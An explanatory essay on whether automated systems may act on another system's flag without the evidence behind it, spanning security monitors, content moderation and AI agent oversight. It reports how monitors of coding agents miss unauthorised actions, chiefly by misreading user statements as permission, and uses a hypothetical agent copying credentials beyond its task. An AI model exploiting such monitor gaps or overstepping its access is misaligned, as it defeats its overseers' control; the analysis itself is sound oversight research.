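# Whether an automated action can rest on another system's flag without the evidence behind it

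## Flags, evidence and the systems that act on them

Automated monitoring software examines events, such as logins, uploads, network connections or the commands of an AI program, and picks out the ones that look harmful. Automated response software acts on them, for instance by blocking a connection or suspending an account. Organisations often give these two jobs to separate systems, sometimes from different vendors. When an event meets a condition of concern, the monitoring system, or monitor, sends a flag (or alert), a message reporting that the condition was met, to an acting system, which carries out the action.

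The acting system often receives a bare flag, which is a verdict without the logs, images or transcripts that the monitor examined. Either that evidence stayed with the monitor or nobody kept it. Whether the acting system may block, suspend, isolate or report on the basis of a bare flag is a practical question in computer security and content moderation. It now also arises in the supervision of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing their own commands.

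### From event to action

Almost every computer on the test network in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) runs a small program from Wazuh, a security monitoring tool. The program compares log entries with a list of rules, 586 of them from a public collection named Sigma. When an entry matches a rule, the program sends a message to a central database. That message is the flag, and in this design it includes the event. Separate defence agents can then make the computers run commands from a prepared set. The handoff, where one system's output becomes another's input, is between the database and those agents.

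*AgenticCyber* (2025) describes a security system made up of several language-model agents. The system combines signals from sources such as log events and video frames into a single score, and once the score passes 0.7, a responder agent can block an internet address or suspend a cloud account. Some designs require an approval step before the action. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues for separating the classification of an alert from the approval of a response and its execution. Choosing the right playbook, the prepared list of steps for a type of incident, does not make those steps safe to carry out, particularly when the evidence is incomplete.

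The actions vary. Microsoft's attack disruption feature isolates a device from the network, cutting its incoming and outgoing traffic, as soon as it detects a human-operated attack. A preview version lets customers extend such actions to outside platforms such as Okta and AWS. Google's automated checks for hijacking and abuse can lead to account suspension, and in November 2026 they wrongly disabled a developer's account, as Sharma reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026). Meta removes files partly by matching photos and videos on its apps against hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, according to its *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an AI agent's session and alert the user, who may let the work continue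 if the alarm was false.

Review, if there is any, happens after the action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that security staff can open the incident and release a contained device or account. Review can also be automated. Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026) reports that AI increasingly decides which accounts break Meta's rules and also handles the appeals. A teacher in Chicago told CBS News, in *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*, that Meta denied his appeal within minutes. He took this as proof that no person had looked at it, though speed alone doesn't prove that.

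### An invented example

In this invented example, a software company lets AI coding agents work on its programs, and a language model monitors their actions. At 14:07, agent 12 copies a file containing the customer database password into a folder outside its project. The monitor sends the flag "agent 12, copying credentials" to a second system, which can revoke the agent's access to everything the company runs.

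Four things could have travelled with that flag.

| Item | What it is | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The records the monitor examined | The transcript of the session, with the copy command, the file's location and the instructions the agent received |
| Justification | The stated link from the evidence to the flag | "The command at 14:07 copied a file on the list of secrets to a folder outside the project" |
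| Provenance | The record of where the flag came from | Version 3.2 of the monitor, working from the full session transcript; sent through the company's alert queue at 14:08 |
| Confidence | How likely the monitor takes the flag to be right | 0.9 |

A flag's evidence, justification, confidence figure and provenance are easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer had asked agent 12 to move the password into the company's vault, and copying the file was a step in that job. The request would appear in the transcript but not in the justification, which is accurate but incomplete, and no confidence figure could convey it. Provenance records what the monitor read. If the monitor had read only the last 40 commands, the acting system could see from that record that there might be an earlier request. The confidence figure of 0.9 is informative only if about nine in ten flags with that figure prove right,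 a match between stated confidence and results known as calibration.

Real messages usually include a little of one item and none of the rest. When Anthropic revoked more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, its notice said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" and that a team had reviewed them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces the text. The notice gives some provenance and the beginning of a justification, since it mentions the Usage Policy, but it doesn't name a clause or describe any of the signals. Anthropic later restored access, and the firm's technology chief called the episode a false positive. A customer notice is a poor guide to what the automated systems passed to Anthropic's reviewers, who may have had far more information than Belo did.

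### How evidence goes missing

Some evidence is never recorded. The trade publication SC Media points out that if a sensor was not capturing DNS queries (the lookups that turn a site's name into an address) when an automated response fired, no later analysis will recover them.

Other evidence exists but stays with the monitor's owner. In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data for child sexual abuse material before using the data to train its AI models, and reported what the scanner flagged to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the body Congress set up to receive such tips. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child safety officials complained that Amazon had not said where the material came from. In a statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon answered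 that its safeguards for training data could not supply the same detail as its consumer-facing tools. Amazon has since said that it has identified "actionable information" to include in future reports where available, so at least part of the missing detail seems to have been information Amazon left out of its reports.

Summaries lose evidence too. The sample summary in *AgenticCyber* reports a coordinated breach and gives an address to block, but cites no log entry or video frame. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how signs of doubt move through systems built on language models, describes the general mechanism. One component produces a signal about a word or a single step, but a later component has to decide about a whole response or run, so something in between averages the signal, applies a threshold to it or rewords it. In the extreme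 case, the result is a score with no reason attached. When a signature, a fixed pattern that a monitor looks for, triggers an alert, the alert includes the rule and the matching value, but SC Media notes that a behavioural model's score includes neither.

Evidence can expire or go stale. SC Media opens with an unnamed network, best read as an illustration, on which an automated response isolated a production segment at 03:14. Six hours later, reviewers could not reconstruct which traffic had triggered it, although nothing had malfunctioned, because the retention period for the raw records had ended and the score was gone too. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* warns against turning alerts directly into blocking rules on networks where computers share addresses or receive new ones automatically, because the address may belong to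 a different machine by the time the block takes effect. In the invented example, the engineer might change the database password at 14:10, and a flag that reaches the acting system at 14:15 would then describe a danger that had passed.

Finally, the law may restrict access to the evidence, or the monitor's owner may withhold it deliberately. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, an older account that relies on reporting by The Guardian, describes how US police and NCMEC needed a warrant to open an automated report unless someone at the reporting company had already reviewed the content. Getting a warrant could take days or weeks. Hash sharing withholds the original image by design. Meta passes hashes to other companies through an industry programme named Lantern, and a company that receives a hash can find copies of an image without holding the original.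 Owners of monitors may also keep their detection rules secret so that attackers cannot work around them.

How an acting system can respond to a gap in the evidence depends on how the gap arose. If the monitor kept a record but did not send it, the system can request it. If the record is out of date, the system can check it against current conditions. If nobody recorded the evidence, there is nothing to request. Similarly, Xia and colleagues argue that once a sign of doubt is lost at the interface between two technical components, human oversight further along cannot restore it.

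### Three separate questions

When people argue about flags that come without evidence, they tend to treat three questions as one, though the answers often differ: whether the flag is likely to be right, whether acting on it is justified, and whether anyone can explain the action afterwards.

Amazon's scanner raised 1,098,047 flags in 2025. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.60% false, so any single flag was very probably wrong. Amazon says it deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold. Removing the flagged files from the training data is easy to defend, since the company had scanned billions of items and could spare a million of them. Reporting the same files to NCMEC on the same unreliable flags is much harder to defend, and Amazon ended up retracting 1,093,671 reports.

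An action can also be wrong when the flag behind it is right. Agent 12 did copy a credential, so the flag is true, but revoking the agent's access would be a mistake if the engineer had asked for the copy. Part of the problem is that a flag can only be right about a particular claim, and the two systems may not have the same claim in mind. The monitor's 0.9 might refer to the copying, while the acting system treats it as the probability of theft. Xia and colleagues call what a signal is about its "object of concern", and observe that it can shift between systems while the signal stays the same.

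Even when it is clear what a flag claims, a good hit rate doesn't settle whether acting on it is justified. One policy simulated in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) isolated a user or machine whenever a language model judged a case malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of them on harmless cases, so seven in eight were right. Whether an organisation should accept two wrongful isolations a day depends on whom it cuts off and for how long, and the hit rate measures neither.

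Explaining an action is also different from showing that it was correct. The 03:14 isolation may have stopped a real attack, but nobody will ever know. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* quotes a notice in which Google told the developer, Noah Dunnagan, that his account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot". Within two days Google had attributed the suspension to a false positive in its anti-hijacking systems. The suspension then had a general explanation, but it was still an error. Sharma adds that Dunnagan had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form.

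The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell users the reasons for their moderation decisions, and online platforms must also file these statements in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page showed 3,244,074,007 of them in late July 2026. But anyone who wants to check a stated reason also needs the evidence behind it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears users' disputes with social media platforms, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them (72%), it found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where the centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

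When Appeals Centre Europe could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, and 35% of the time on suspensions. These rates cover only cases where people chose to complain, so they do not measure how often platforms err in general. The default decisions do not measure error either, because many of those suspensions may have been correct and the centre could not tell which.

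There are three views on when a system may act on another system's flag. The first is that it may act on the flag alone if the monitor that raised it has a good enough record, because checking takes time and repeats the monitor's work. The second is that it must have the evidence first, because without it the system cannot check whether the flag is true. The third is that the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a flag alone might be enough to pause an agent for five minutes but not to revoke its access.

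## The case for acting on the flag alone

A monitor's flag is itself evidence if the receiver knows how often the monitor errs. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of every 100 real credential thefts and 1 of every 100 harmless events. A flag then makes theft more likely, and the receiver can work out how much more likely without seeing the monitor's data.

### How much a flag raises the probability

The calculation needs three numbers. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 1%. The base rate is the share of all examined events that are real cases, here 1 in 1,000.

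Write C for the condition (theft) and F for the flag. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives

P(C | F) = P(C) × P(F | C) / P(F)

P(not C | F) = P(not C) × P(F | not C) / P(F)

Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(F) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of theft before the flag arrives, 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a theft than a harmless event, 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 95 to 999, or an 8.7% probability of theft. Counting events gives the same result. Among 100,000 events, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 thefts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, so 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct.

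If the base rate is instead 1 in 20, perhaps because the company sends the monitor only sessions in which an agent has opened a file of secrets, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the posterior odds are 95 to 19. The same message from the same monitor is then right 83% of the time.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false-positive rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70%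 lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Published error rates for real monitors of AI agents can now be put into the formula. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. A fast filter outputs only yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. The two stages together flagged 0.4% of the harmless commands and missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

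| Monitor | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented credentials monitor | 95 | 8.7% | 83% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 11 | 1.1% | 37% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | about 208 | 17% | 92% |

The two-stage version misses more, but its flags are far more reliable because it raises so few false alarms. Anthropic uses the fast filter to select commands for a closer look at the same transcript, not to block them.

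This arithmetic is not an argument against acting on a bare flag as such. Even if only 8.7% of flags are right, a flag raises the probability of theft 87-fold, and the receiver can use the same calculation to work out how good a monitor has to be. For nine flags in ten to be right at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor with a 95% detection rate would need a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 9,500. Some monitors seem to have false-positive rates that low. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions in five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Even if all of them were false, the rate would be below 1 in 10,000. But real cases are probably rarer there too, since many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the low rate doesn't show how often the other alerts were right.

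*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that a receiver that ignores the base rate will act on every flag and pay for many false alarms, while one that dismisses flags because most are false makes the detector useless. Automation makes the first mistake more likely. Axelsson expected human operators to lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false, but an automated system with a fixed rule would respond to each flag the same way, however many earlier ones had been false.

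A system can also combine bare flags from several monitors. In wireless sensor networks, for example, battery-powered devices often send a central computer a single bit, "present" or "absent". *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the best rule for combining such bits, the Chair–Varshney rule. It gives each sensor a weight that depends only on how often its bit reads "present" when the condition holds and when it doesn't. In effect, the computer multiplies the sensors' likelihood ratios.

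Suppose a second credentials monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it also flags agent 12, its likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability of theft from 8.7% to 60%. If it does not, the probability falls to 2%. The acting system reads no transcript in either case. The rule assumes that the monitors err independently. It is the best only among rules that use just the monitors' yes-or-no outputs, since these discard information that a score would have kept.

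### Reasons to leave the evidence where it is

The most common argument for acting on the flag alone is speed. If agent 12 has copied a password at 14:07, somebody could use it by 14:08. Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo (2013) say in *Distributed detection and estimation in wireless sensor networks* that such a network exists to reach a correct decision reliably and quickly, which does not require delivering every measurement to the centre. However, their sensors run on batteries and share a radio channel. Between two servers in one company, a transcript takes very little time to send, and most of the delay would come from examining it a second time. Only flagged events would be delayed, about 1 in 90 in the credentials example. So the argument is strong where a second or two matters or a person would have to do the checking, and weaker elsewhere.

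Privacy is another reason to act on the flag alone. The transcript of agent 12's session may contain the database password and any customer records the agent opened. Sending it to the acting system would create another copy of the secret that the action is meant to protect. Meta's hash sharing applies the same logic to far more sensitive material. Redaction can help, but redaction software makes mistakes, and it may remove lines the receiver needs.

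Specialisation matters most when the evidence is hard to read. A program that revokes access rights may be a few hundred lines of code that can't interpret a session transcript, a video frame or the internal workings of a behavioural model. If it could interpret them as well as the monitor does, the company would hardly need a separate monitor. Still, some checks take no expertise. Almost anyone could check agent 12's transcript for an engineer's request to move the password.

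A flag without its evidence also contains less text that an attacker might have written. This leaves fewer opportunities for prompt injection, in which a language model treats planted text as an instruction. Anthropic withholds the contents of files and web pages from its classifier for this reason.

### Relying on reasons one does not have

People often rely on verdicts without seeing the evidence behind them. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, who doesn't. B has not done the research and couldn't, can't judge its merits, and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it.

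Hardwig's main argument is that requiring people to have the evidence themselves would lead to absurd results. Most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Experts also defer to each other. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

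He limits this by requiring that a chain of people relying on each other end with somebody who has the evidence. B may also refuse to defer if B suspects the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument directly.

Hardwig also holds that B's reasons, though good, are not evidence for the claim itself, and that the case for the claim is no stronger after B discovers that A has evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees, and argues that B's good reason to trust the expert is evidence for B that the claim is true. The odds calculation supports Almassi. If flags arrive 95 times as often when there is a theft as when there isn't, a receiver that knows nothing else should raise its estimate of theft when one arrives. But Hardwig's further point that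 B's reasons depend on A's still matters when the receiver has already studied the whole transcript. It should not then give the flag full weight, because the flag largely summarizes the same material.

### A monitor that cannot be questioned

Unlike Hardwig's expert, a monitor that sends only a flag can't answer questions. Hardwig expects little from questioning as a test of expertise, because it exposes only the more obvious quacks and the expert still judges whether a layperson's objection is any good. But questioning also lets the layperson tell the expert something the expert didn't know. An engineer could tell a human analyst that she had asked agent 12 to move the password, and the analyst might withdraw the alarm. She couldn't tell a monitor that had sent its flag and moved on to the next session.

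US courts have had to decide how far to trust drug-detection dogs, which cannot explain their alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog named Aldo alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck during a traffic stop. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Florida's highest court held that the search was unlawful because the state had not produced fuller records, including how often Aldo had alerted in the field when no drugs were there. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that good results in controlled tests can be enough to trust a dog's alert if the defendant doesn't undermine those results.

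The Court preferred tests because the examiners know where they have hidden the drugs. On the road, a dog may have responded correctly to a lingering smell even when officers find no drugs, and officers rarely learn of drugs a dog has missed. This reasoning is close to the argument for acting on a bare flag, since a tested record takes the place of an explanation.

But a controlled test measures only the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and a receiver also needs the base rate to judge how likely a flag is to be right. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court to revisit use of dogs as basis for drug searches* (2012) cites Chicago Tribune data from several suburban police districts, where only 44% of car searches that followed a dog's alert turned up drugs or drug paraphernalia. If 1 in 20 of the cars sniffed had contained them, the alerts would have a likelihood ratio of about 15.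 With the same ratio, alerts on a test course where half the cars contain drugs would be right 94% of the time. Reason's *How Even a 'Well-Trained Narcotics Detection Dog' Can Be Wrong*, an opinion piece, argues that even well-designed tests greatly exaggerate what an alert shows in real conditions. The difference in base rates alone could produce a large gap between test and field results.

The Court also let defendants contest a particular alert, for example if the handler had cued the dog or the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. An alert can therefore justify a search on the spot, and the defence can question the handler about it later. In an automated pipeline, the monitor's owner corresponds to the handler, and Hardwig's worry about bias applies more naturally to the owner than to the software. The owner publishes the error rates and chooses the threshold, and a threshold that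 suits the owner, as Amazon's over-inclusive one suited Amazon, may not suit the receiver.

### When the published error rates do not hold

The most serious objection to acting on the flag alone is that the supporting calculation uses error rates from the monitor owner's tests, and the receiver's events may differ from those tested. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate on 10,000 commands from its own employees' sessions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier has run by default on several subscription plans since August 2026, and those plans' users probably do more varied work. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 9% and 30%.

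Errors also cluster around questions of permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A company whose agents often handle borrowed credentials or shared files will have more cases that depend on permission, so its error rates could be very different from the published ones.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that shows how much the rates can vary. The researchers placed targets the agent was allowed to touch next to similar ones it was not. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, then judged whether each of 253 actions was authorised, with human verification. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions and 22 of the 111 authorised ones. Its detection rate was 19.0% and its false-positive rate 19.8%, for a likelihood ratio of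 about 1. Abdelkader and colleagues note that a report is no evidence of a condition if it is equally likely whether or not the condition holds.

Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the kinds of action the classifier does judge, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, which again gives a likelihood ratio near 1. BestHub says these results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the experiment deliberately concentrated on borderline cases. They are not an estimate for ordinary work. But a flag without its evidence would read "agent 12, copying credentials" whether its likelihood ratio was 208 or 1.

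Counting flags helps the receiver a little. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the hypothetical credentials monitor should send about 1,094 flags per 100,000 events. If 3,000 arrive, the receiver can tell that something has changed, but not whether thefts or false alarms have increased. If the monitor starts to miss real thefts, the count hardly changes, because nearly all the flags were already false.

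A better answer for defenders of bare flags is to test the monitor on the receiver's own events, so that individual flags don't need evidence attached. Aldo's handler did something similar every week, hiding drugs in some vehicles and leaving others empty. A company could plant fake thefts among its agents' sessions to measure the detection rate, and have people review a sample of ordinary sessions to measure the false-positive rate.

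To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 sessions that it knew to be harmless, with no false flags among them. To know they were harmless, it would have to keep their records and have someone examine them. Even then, the result would be an average over many sessions, and it would not have shown that an engineer had asked agent 12 to copy the file.

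## The case for requiring the evidence first

A monitor's tested error rate describes its flags in general, but revoking access affects one agent at one moment. People who would require the evidence first argue that each action needs its own support, which must be current, concern the specific case, and come with authority to act.

The acting system can't tell from the flag "agent 12, copying credentials" whether someone has changed the password since 14:07, whether an engineer asked for the copy, or whether the company considers one copied secret enough reason to cut off all of an agent's access. A better monitor would raise fewer flags on copies that engineers had asked for, but it couldn't account for a password changed after it sent the flag or supply a permission the company never gave.

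### Trusting a speaker on a particular occasion

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker defends a related requirement for human testimony. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argues that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is sincere and competent about the topic on that occasion, and may not presume the speaker trustworthy just because nothing suggests otherwise. In conversation, people get many of these reasons by watching for signs of lying or confusion, often unconsciously. Fricker thinks a general presumption of trust would excuse gullibility.

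Fricker asks for less than the evidence, so her view allows the reliance on experts that Hardwig defends. But a bare flag gives the acting system almost no signs of reliability to check. A person who is guessing may hesitate, whereas the flag about agent 12 would have the same wording however little the monitor had read. A published false-positive rate is probably a positive reason in Fricker's sense. The receiver would still need some sign that the monitor was working normally this time, and the flag's provenance could provide part of that.

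### Oma's passport

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, go further than Fricker by giving a formal account of when a system may rely on a message and act on it. The title, taken from Magritte's painting of a pipe, refers to the idea that a message represents a fact or a permission but isn't one.

In the main example, an AI agent helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The successful check stays in the agent's context (the text it is working from) and is still true of the earlier draft, but it doesn't justify treating the new draft as ready.

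Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish between a reliable claim and a justified use of it. They judge a claim's reliability against the accepted facts and rules of the domain, the sources the system has selected, and the messages in its current context. Each may support the claim, refute it, do both or do neither. The claim is reliable only if all of them support it, none refutes it, and the source behind the message supports that specific claim.

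An action must also pass checks on its evidence, authority and effect before the system takes it. Alglave and Cousot call a piece of recorded evidence a witness. The table applies their four checks to Oma's edited draft and to the invented case of agent 12.

| Check | What must hold | Marking Oma's edited draft as ready | Revoking agent 12's access on a bare flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claims in the message, and any others the action requires, are reliable | Fails: nothing supports the claim that the new draft is ready | The flag reports copying, but revocation may require theft |
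| Witness | The action cites recorded evidence that no later event has invalidated | Fails: the form check concerns the old draft | The flag cites no record |
| Authority | The permissions the action needs are on record | Fails: Oma confirmed only the old draft | No approval comes with the flag |
| Proposed change | The action has the effect on record, and the rules allow that effect | Passes | Cutting off all access may go beyond what the company allows for one copied file |

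The witness check can fail because the system can't find a cited record, because no record exists, or because a later event has made the record stale. Oma's agent fails the check because its record is stale, so it would have to repeat the picture and form checks and ask her to confirm again.

In the same example, a neural network can return either of two messages for the same input. One correctly reports that the old draft is ready, and the other reports, without support, that the new draft is ready. The safeguard, the program that runs the checks, accepts the first message and rejects the second. A receiver with only the network's track record, in the form of its overall error rate, would have to give both messages the same weight.

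### Situations that look the same

A safeguard can use only the records and services available to it. Suppose Oma edits her draft just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. The safeguard then has the same information as if she had changed nothing, so it has to make the same decision in both cases, even though marking the draft as ready is right in only one of them.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a safe guard, meaning one that never approves an unacceptable action, can approve all the acceptable actions only if situations it cannot tell apart always require the same decision. If the action is acceptable in some of those situations but not in others, the guard has to refuse it in all of them.

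Agent 12's flag is identical whether or not an engineer asked for the copy, so a guard that must never revoke access wrongly could never revoke it on this flag. More sophisticated software at the receiving end wouldn't help. In the passport example, no computation on the same records can reveal an unrecorded edit, but a second service that observes edits solves the problem. For agent 12, the guard needs the part of the transcript where the request would appear. Refusing to revoke access would not clear the agent. The guard blocks the revocation because it can't rule out a mistake, and it may report a specific reason for refusing only if that reason holds in every situation that looks the same.

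This is the best formal argument for requiring evidence, but it depends on a very strict definition of safety. The theorem doesn't use probabilities. A single possible situation in which the action would be wrong blocks approval, whether it accounts for half of all flags or one in a million. Someone can therefore accept a few wrongful revocations to stop many thefts without contradicting the theorem. Even full transcripts wouldn't be enough if the engineer might have made her request by phone. As Alglave and Cousot acknowledge, a guard that rejects everything is safe, and adding possible situations can only reduce what a safe guard approves.

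Their framework also leaves the hardest judgments to whoever applies it, who has to supply the domain's facts and rules, what each message means, which sources support which claims, who has authority, and what the policy allows. The framework doesn't verify any of this or extract meaning from ordinary prose. Official guidance settles much of this for a passport renewal. But for agent 12, the company would have to define which words from an engineer count as a request to copy a password, and most of the misses by Anthropic's classifier that were examined involved questions of that kind.

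### Proofs that travel with programs

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a method in which the receiver checks the sender's evidence and doesn't need to trust the sender. The method is meant to let a computer safely run a program from an unknown source, for instance inside an operating system, where a faulty instruction might overwrite other programs' memory.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read and write. The sender attaches a formal proof that the program satisfies the policy. The receiver works out from the program itself what logical statement must be true for the program to be safe. The program runs only after a small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes exactly that statement.

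If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the program and the receiver rejects it, or the proof still matches and the altered program is also safe. Finding a proof can be slow and difficult for the sender, but the receiver can check it quickly and mechanically. Necula used the method for packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, and they ran faster than filters made safe by other techniques.

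Most flags can't come with a proof like this. Necula's proofs concern a program that the receiver holds in full and a policy with an exact mathematical meaning, whereas a flag concerns something that happened elsewhere. Any proof that agent 12 stole a password would have to assume that the transcript is genuine and complete, which a proof checker can't establish. Many monitors are also statistical models whose scores don't follow from stated rules, so they have no derivation to attach. The most important claim is often a negative one, in this case that nobody authorised the copy. Alglave and Cousot note that a checkable proof can show that a claim follows from a set of facts and rules, but can't in general show that the opposite claim doesn't follow from them.

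A receiver can partly check a few kinds of flag itself. If a flag reports that a file matches an exact hash, a receiver that has the file can compute the hash. If a flag reports that a log entry matched a fixed rule, a receiver that has both can run the rule again. Either test confirms the match, but the receiver still has to trust whoever listed the hash as malicious or decided that the rule indicates an attack.

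### Shared flags as leads

Where proof is impossible, an institution can still require an investigation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs Lantern, a programme through which Meta and other companies share flags called signals. These include hashes, web addresses and reports of behaviour such as repeated unwanted contact with children. According to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*, a company that receives a signal assesses it independently and investigates possible violations of its own policies before acting. The programme "does not facilitate automated enforcement actions". Since 2024, applicants have also had to confirm that they have staff to review signals manually, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

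The Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern* describes a case from Lantern's pilot phase in which the company MEGA shared web addresses that Meta used to investigate behaviour on its own platforms. Meta removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. MEGA's addresses were a starting point, and Meta presumably identified the accounts from its own records.

BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warns that signals lose more of their context when they move between platforms, and that a mistake may do more harm if several companies act on it.

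Cifas, a British non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database, in which banks and other members record cases of fraud and look up applicants. Its leaflet *Information for Consumers* states that a member who finds a record "must not simply reject an application or close a facility". The member has to investigate further and confirm that the personal details on the application are correct. A companion leaflet of the same name, on the Insider Threat Database, applies the same rule to job applicants and existing staff.

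Cifas imposes this duty even though its flags have better support than most. Its *National Fraud Database Principles* let a member file a case only with clear, relevant and rigorous evidence, which the member must be able to retrieve later. But a well-supported record can still be a poor guide to a new application. Cifas may keep the information for up to six years. It also records victims of identity fraud, labelled separately from suspects, so that members take extra care with applications in their names. The label can't show whether the applicant is the victim or an impostor, and a bank that rejected everyone with a record would turn away victims Cifas is trying to protect.

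The rule may be looser in practice than the leaflet suggests. In a guest post published by Cifas (2018), an analyst at the software firm TruNarrative welcomed a revised handbook that let members decline some applicants automatically. According to the public summary of the principles, members should interpret the data proportionately, but the summary doesn't include a ban on acting on a match alone. However, Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* describes rejections and closures as coming "after an investigation". These documents are hard to reconcile unless an automated check can count as the investigation.

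Lantern and Cifas ask the receiver to look for evidence of its own, and don't require the sender to hand over all its evidence before the receiver acts. The receiver's own evidence can corroborate the flag in a way that rereading the sender's files could not. This only works if the receiver has relevant records and the flag contains enough detail to find them. Lantern's financial members, such as Western Union and PayPal, found signals more useful when they included a confirmed transaction with a date and an amount. The Tech Coalition described getting these firms enough context as an "ongoing challenge". A program that only manages access rights may have no records about agent 12 beyond a list of its permissions.

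### Repeated work and lost time

Checking the flags repeats only a small part of the monitor's work, though duplication is the usual objection to this view. The invented credentials monitor raises 1,094 flags per 100,000 events. At five minutes each, a person could check those flags in about 91 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all the events. The check can also be narrower than the original examination. For agent 12, it could consist of searching the transcript for a request and looking in the vault to see whether the password has changed. Flags from a behavioural model are harder to check, because there may be no quick test that would confirm or refute them.

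Even so, reviewing the evidence can take enough time to undermine the rule. Companies shared nearly a million signals through Lantern in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. At one minute each, a million reviews would take over 16,000 hours. Companies choose which signals to take in, so none has to review them all. But BSR warns that companies without enough resources may act on signals without review. They would then be relying on flags alone, despite a formal commitment to check them.

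The objection that checking comes too late is stronger, but it doesn't apply everywhere. The Tech Coalition reports that one company that had just joined Lantern compared past signals with recent high-risk interactions on its platform. The company found several users discussing the sexual abuse of their own children and reported them to NCMEC. The old signals were still valuable as leads, although earlier action might have prevented some of the abuse. If a password is stolen, though, the thief could easily use it before a five-minute review is finished.

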